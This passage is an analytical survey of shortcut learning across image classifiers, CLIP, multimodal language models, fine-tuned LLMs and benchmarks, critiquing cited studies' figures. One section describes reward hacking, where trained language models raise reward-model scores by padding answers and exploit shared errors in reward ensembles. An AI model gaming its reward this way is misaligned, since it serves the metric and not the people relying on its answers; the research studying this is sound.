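3. Caption the training images with another model, extract phrases from the captions, and remove every phrase related to a class. "Firemen" stays because ImageNet has no such class.
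4. Score each remaining phrase $c$, with vector $M(c)$, for each class.
5. Sort the scores and keep the phrases before the point where the curve flattens out.

The score in the fourth step is

$$s_k(c) = w_k^\top M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^\top M(c)$$

A phrase's score for class $k$ is high when the phrase lies much closer to that class than to the class it resembles least. On Waterbirds, the top phrases included "swimming in the water" and "boat in the water" for waterbirds, and "forest floor" and "bamboo forest" for landbirds. The method therefore recovered the shortcut that the dataset's designers had put in.

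Păduraru and colleagues describe this as reading the drift of the weights during training, but the score uses the final weights, and these contain the starting point as well:

$$w_k^\top M(c) = (w_k^0)^\top M(c) + (w_k - w_k^0)^\top M(c)$$

The vectors for "firemen" and "fire truck" were presumably close before any training on ImageNet. A high score can come from the first term, which CLIP supplied, or from the second, which the new data added. Păduraru and colleagues think that the shortcuts come mostly from the new data, but concede that separating the two sources formally is an open problem. With 1,000 classes, subtracting the minimum is also a weak test of whether a phrase belongs to one class in particular. (The project's page on bit-ml instead subtracts the highest similarity with any other class, which would be stricter.)

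To check that the phrases matter, they generated 1,000 images for each of several descriptions and inspected the images by hand. The classifier was a linear probe on CLIP ViT-L/14.

| Picture | Correct label | Label for something not in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | 100.0% | fire truck, 0.0% |
| Peafowl with firemen | 5.3% | fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | 47.5% | crossword, 0.0% |
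| The same dog in the lap of a man reading a newspaper | 0.9% | crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | 99.8% | American lobster, 0.0% |
| The same breed near shrimp and pasta | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The abstract's claim that shortcuts reduce accuracy by up to 95% refers to cases like the peafowl, which involve one class and one added object in generated pictures. The probe's accuracy on ImageNet as a whole did not fall nearly that much. The size of the effect depends on the pictures. On 20 pictures of a peafowl and a firefighter generated by ChatGPT-4o, the probe was right half the time. Păduraru and colleagues report the same result for real photographs from a news search, without saying how many they used.

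The peafowl result is hard to explain except as a shortcut, since the probe classified nearly every picture as a fire truck. The pasta result is weaker evidence because the probe predicted neither the dog nor the lobster for about half of the pictures, and ImageNet has a carbonara class, which would be a defensible label for a picture of pasta.

### The same shortcuts in other networks

Păduraru and colleagues say that the shortcuts persist under full fine-tuning and transfer to other models. They tested this by running the same pictures through dozens of other ImageNet classifiers, most of which had all their weights trained on ImageNet, rather than by fully fine-tuning CLIP. Every network in the table recognised the peafowl in 100% of the pictures that showed it on its own.

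| Network | Peafowl with firemen | Bernese mountain dog alone | The dog with shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, original weights | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 96.0% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| ViT-L/16, Instagram pretraining, fully fine-tuned | 92.1% | 100.0% | 93.3% |
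| ViT-H/14, Instagram pretraining, fully fine-tuned | 99.4% | 98.5% | 86.4% |

The shortcuts transfer, since firemen also mislead networks unrelated to CLIP. But they transfer very unevenly, and firemen barely affect several of the better networks. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture and training images but different training recipes. The newer recipe cut the errors from about 70% to 20% without additional pretraining data.

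Pretraining on Instagram pictures and their hashtags had a similar effect on ViT-L/16, which supports the view that pretraining itself reduces shortcut reliance. The CLIP result is an exception. CLIP also had a great deal of pretraining, but only AlexNet did worse on the peafowl with firemen. One possible reason is that captions often mention firemen and fire trucks together, so CLIP learned to associate them during pretraining.

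Păduraru and colleagues' appendix also includes two versions of six of the networks with Instagram pretraining, one with only a new last layer and one with full fine-tuning, but they don't discuss how the versions compare. Full fine-tuning was better on the peafowl with firemen for four of the six networks, while training only the last layer was better on the dog with shrimp and pasta for five. The fully fine-tuned versions also take larger images as input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but the results don't support the idea that either method is generally safer.

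The effect was much smaller in a test on text. Păduraru and colleagues trained a classifier to detect whether chest X-ray notes report an abnormality, using representations from mGTE, a text-embedding model. BEE flagged "chest examination" as a shortcut for notes without an abnormality. Adding this phrase to every note raised recall by 2.1% for notes without an abnormality and lowered it by 2.2% for notes with one.

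### Multimodal language models

Wang and colleagues tested two early multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in words, on CounterAnimal with 20 labels to choose from. LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) fell from 40.1% accuracy on easy photographs to 30.1% on hard ones, and MiniGPT-4 fell from 48.0% to 39.7%. These drops are smaller in percentage points than most of CLIP's, but LLaVA still lost a quarter of its accuracy.

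*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tests more broadly by automating the search for shortcuts. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear with an object, such as a road for a fire hydrant, and discards unsuitable ones. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is present. The researchers ask the model being tested whether it sees the object, using three different wordings, and compare its answers for the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs. The difference shows how far recognition depends on the cue when the object is present, and how often the cue makes the model report the object when it is absent.

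In tests, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) and GPT-4o-mini all relied significantly on shortcut cues. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in 88.0% of cases with the cue and 67.6% without it. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. The cues also made GPT-4o-mini report absent objects 26 times as often, although the rate could still be low if the model rarely makes this mistake without them.

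For each object, Hosseini and colleagues keep the cue with the largest difference, which biases the figures upwards. If none of 32 independent cues mattered and each measured difference had a standard error of three points, the largest would still be about six points on average. They checked their results against a random baseline and found that chance doesn't explain them, so much of the 20-point loss is probably real, but that figure describes the worst cue for each object, not a typical one. As with CounterAnimal, an object may also be smaller or partly hidden in the photographs that lack the cue.

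Asking the model to reason first, or combining several prompts, helped slightly in some situations, but telling it which cue to ignore brought no meaningful improvement. The image encoder alone showed the same biases, so part of the problem arises before the language model processes the input. Another benchmark, *MM-SpuBench* (2024), also found that both open and closed multimodal models relied on shortcuts, to varying degrees.

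### Fine-tuned language models

A language model can pick up a new shortcut from a small amount of fine-tuning data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, an ACL student workshop paper, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. In a chosen share of the reviews, Singh put the negative ones in capitals and the positive ones in lower case, and left the rest unchanged.

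With no such cue in the training data, Llama classified 93.2% of ordinary reviews correctly and Gemma 91.8%. When 99% of the training examples had the cue, Llama's accuracy fell to 49.0% and Gemma's to 60.2%. Llama did no better than guessing, even though its pretraining must have taught it a lot about which words express approval. Only 20 training reviews lacked the cue at 99%, and none contradicted it the way a waterbird on land contradicts the background cue. In a later experiment with 10,000 training examples, 100 of them without the cue, Llama scored 69.6% and Gemma 61.2%.

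The drop in score was smaller with a natural shortcut. When word overlap between the two sentences matched the label in 99% of MultiNLI training pairs, Llama scored 95.8% on test pairs where it always matched and 81.1% on balanced ones. The kind of cue also matters. Singh marked positive reviews with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:", and Gemma still scored 84.2% on ordinary reviews when these markers matched the label in 99% of training reviews.

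To explain the difference, Singh fits two linear probes to the model's representation, one for the label and one for the shortcut. If their weights are $w_c$ and $w_s$, the measure of entanglement is

$$\text{CDRE} = \left|\frac{w_c^\top w_s}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}\right|$$

which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. It rose early in training and stayed high with capital letters but remained low with the speaker labels, even though the probe could detect those labels easily. Singh then added a penalty on this alignment to the training loss. Accuracy on ordinary or balanced examples rose for both models with capital letters and with shared words, but not with the speaker labels.

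These gains need replication because each comes from a single random seed and all four are exactly 10.0 points, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The damage from the shortcut is more believable because it appears in both models and grows steadily as the cue becomes more common. It also fits the feature-strength study of Qwen3-1.7B, where short planted strings were strong features under fine-tuning.

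### Length as a shortcut in reward models

Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, in which people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training minimizes

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,\,y^+)-r(x,\,y^-)\right)}}$$

Suppose the preferred answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A reward model that only counted words would be right 60% of the time, so length is a useful but weak shortcut. In an ordinary classifier, a slight reliance on length would cause a few errors. But a language model is then trained to maximize the reward model's score, and it can raise that score by making every answer longer.

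In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that models built on LLaMA-7B achieved most of their increase in reward during training by giving longer answers. Training with a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from the trained reward model. After trying many ways of controlling length, they traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had picked up the length bias from the preference data.

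Reward models are also one of the few cases where researchers have tried a form of diversification on the shortcut itself. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues combined several reward models built on T5, a language model from 2019. Combinations of models from separate pretraining runs generalized better than combinations of models that shared one pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. This agrees with Zhang and Bottou's finding that separate training runs produce different features. But the language model still exploited the combined score, because all the reward models made some of the same errors. Shah's networks had the same problem, since they all chose the digit.

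### Larger models, better data and instructions

The CLIP results give some support to the view that these failures are temporary, since both larger models and better data reduced the drop. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), an older study of ImageNet classifiers, also found that more accurate models were generally less vulnerable to misleading images. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection helped, but fine-tuning on the smaller one undid part of the gain. However, even the largest CLIP model tested on CounterAnimal still lost 10.6 points, and the slow improvement from adding unfiltered data suggests that a larger collection brings its own correlations.

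Explicit instructions about which features to use or ignore have had mixed results. They failed in SpurLens, where the researchers told an already trained model what to ignore. They worked fairly well in the feature-strength study, where the instruction named the intended feature and was present throughout fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to connect the instruction with that feature, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

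### What the benchmarks can measure

Many papers that propose new methods do not address these questions because they test on old models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. This makes its results comparable with earlier ones but does not show whether the method would improve a model with better pretraining.

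Park and colleagues' comparison also illustrates how much the ranking of methods depends on the dataset. PDE adds training data gradually, ElRep penalizes large representations, and SCER is their own method. MetaShift, like Waterbirds, tests how models handle changed surroundings.

| Worst group, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% |
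| PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| ElRep | 88.8% | 91.4% | 72.1% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% |

PDE and ElRep improve on ERM by about 20 points or more on Waterbirds and CelebA, but are worse than ERM on MetaShift. A comparison on only the first two datasets would have favored both methods. The figures also come from several papers with different training settings, which makes them harder to compare. For example, Group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds here, while Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with the same method and the same kind of network.

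*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) finds that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance. It recommends that practitioners choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

The test images may also have been in a large model's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this overlap between CLIP's pretraining data and the usual ImageNet variants. They used recent photographs for CounterAnimal, but the set has been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on it. Such contamination normally makes a model look more robust than it is. Failure on these images is therefore still good evidence of a shortcut, but a model may succeed only because it memorized them.

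Hosseini and colleagues think that Waterbirds and CelebA are no longer difficult for multimodal language models in zero-shot use. But Waterbirds is difficult for CLIP ViT-L/14, whose zero-shot accuracy on the worst group was 35.2% in Păduraru and colleagues' experiments. Some of that failure may come from the label, because the word "waterbird" itself suggests water.

### From finding shortcuts to fixing them

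Most of this evidence shows only that the models use shortcuts. Methods like DivDis fit several heads to a task-specific training set, which a zero-shot test doesn't have, so they don't apply without modification. If CLIP associates vultures with the sky, changing the pretraining data may fix the problem, and filtering that data has already proved useful.

Păduraru and colleagues come closest to testing a remedy on a large model. They removed the minority groups from three benchmarks to make the correlation complete, and trained linear probes on CLIP ViT-L/14 for images and mGTE for text. They then added a penalty for each shortcut phrase $b$ that BEE had found:

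$$\mathcal{L}(b) = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(w_k^\top M(b) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j^\top M(b)\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is a constant. The penalty is zero when every class's weights are equally similar to the phrase. On Waterbirds, "boat in the water" may then no longer count in favour of either kind of bird.

| Worst group | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
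|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no training | 35.2% | 72.8% | 33.1% |
| Linear probe | 43.2% | 9.6% | 18.6% |
| Linear probe, penalty on random phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% | 19.1% |
| Linear probe, penalty on BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% | 31.3% |

The penalty helps on two of the three datasets, and the comparison with random phrases shows that naming the right shortcut matters. The penalty needs no counterexamples or group labels. However, it steers a single classifier away from particular features, so it is not a form of diversification.

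On CelebA, zero-shot CLIP classified 72.8% of the worst group correctly, so its representation clearly contained hair colour in a usable form. Training a probe on completely correlated data reduced this to 9.6%, and adding the penalty recovered almost none of the loss. Any diversification method for such a model should therefore have to beat the zero-shot classifier as well as ERM.

None of these studies of large models trains diverse heads on the same representation and compares them with such alternatives. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a setting that would suit this comparison. It uses CounterAnimal's photographs to build training sets of two similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, in which each animal appears against only one background. The test set reverses the pairings. With such data, one could give the same frozen model and the same few labels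 to DivDis, a new last layer and a zero-shot classifier, and include the unlabelled photographs that DivDis needs when comparing how much data each method uses.
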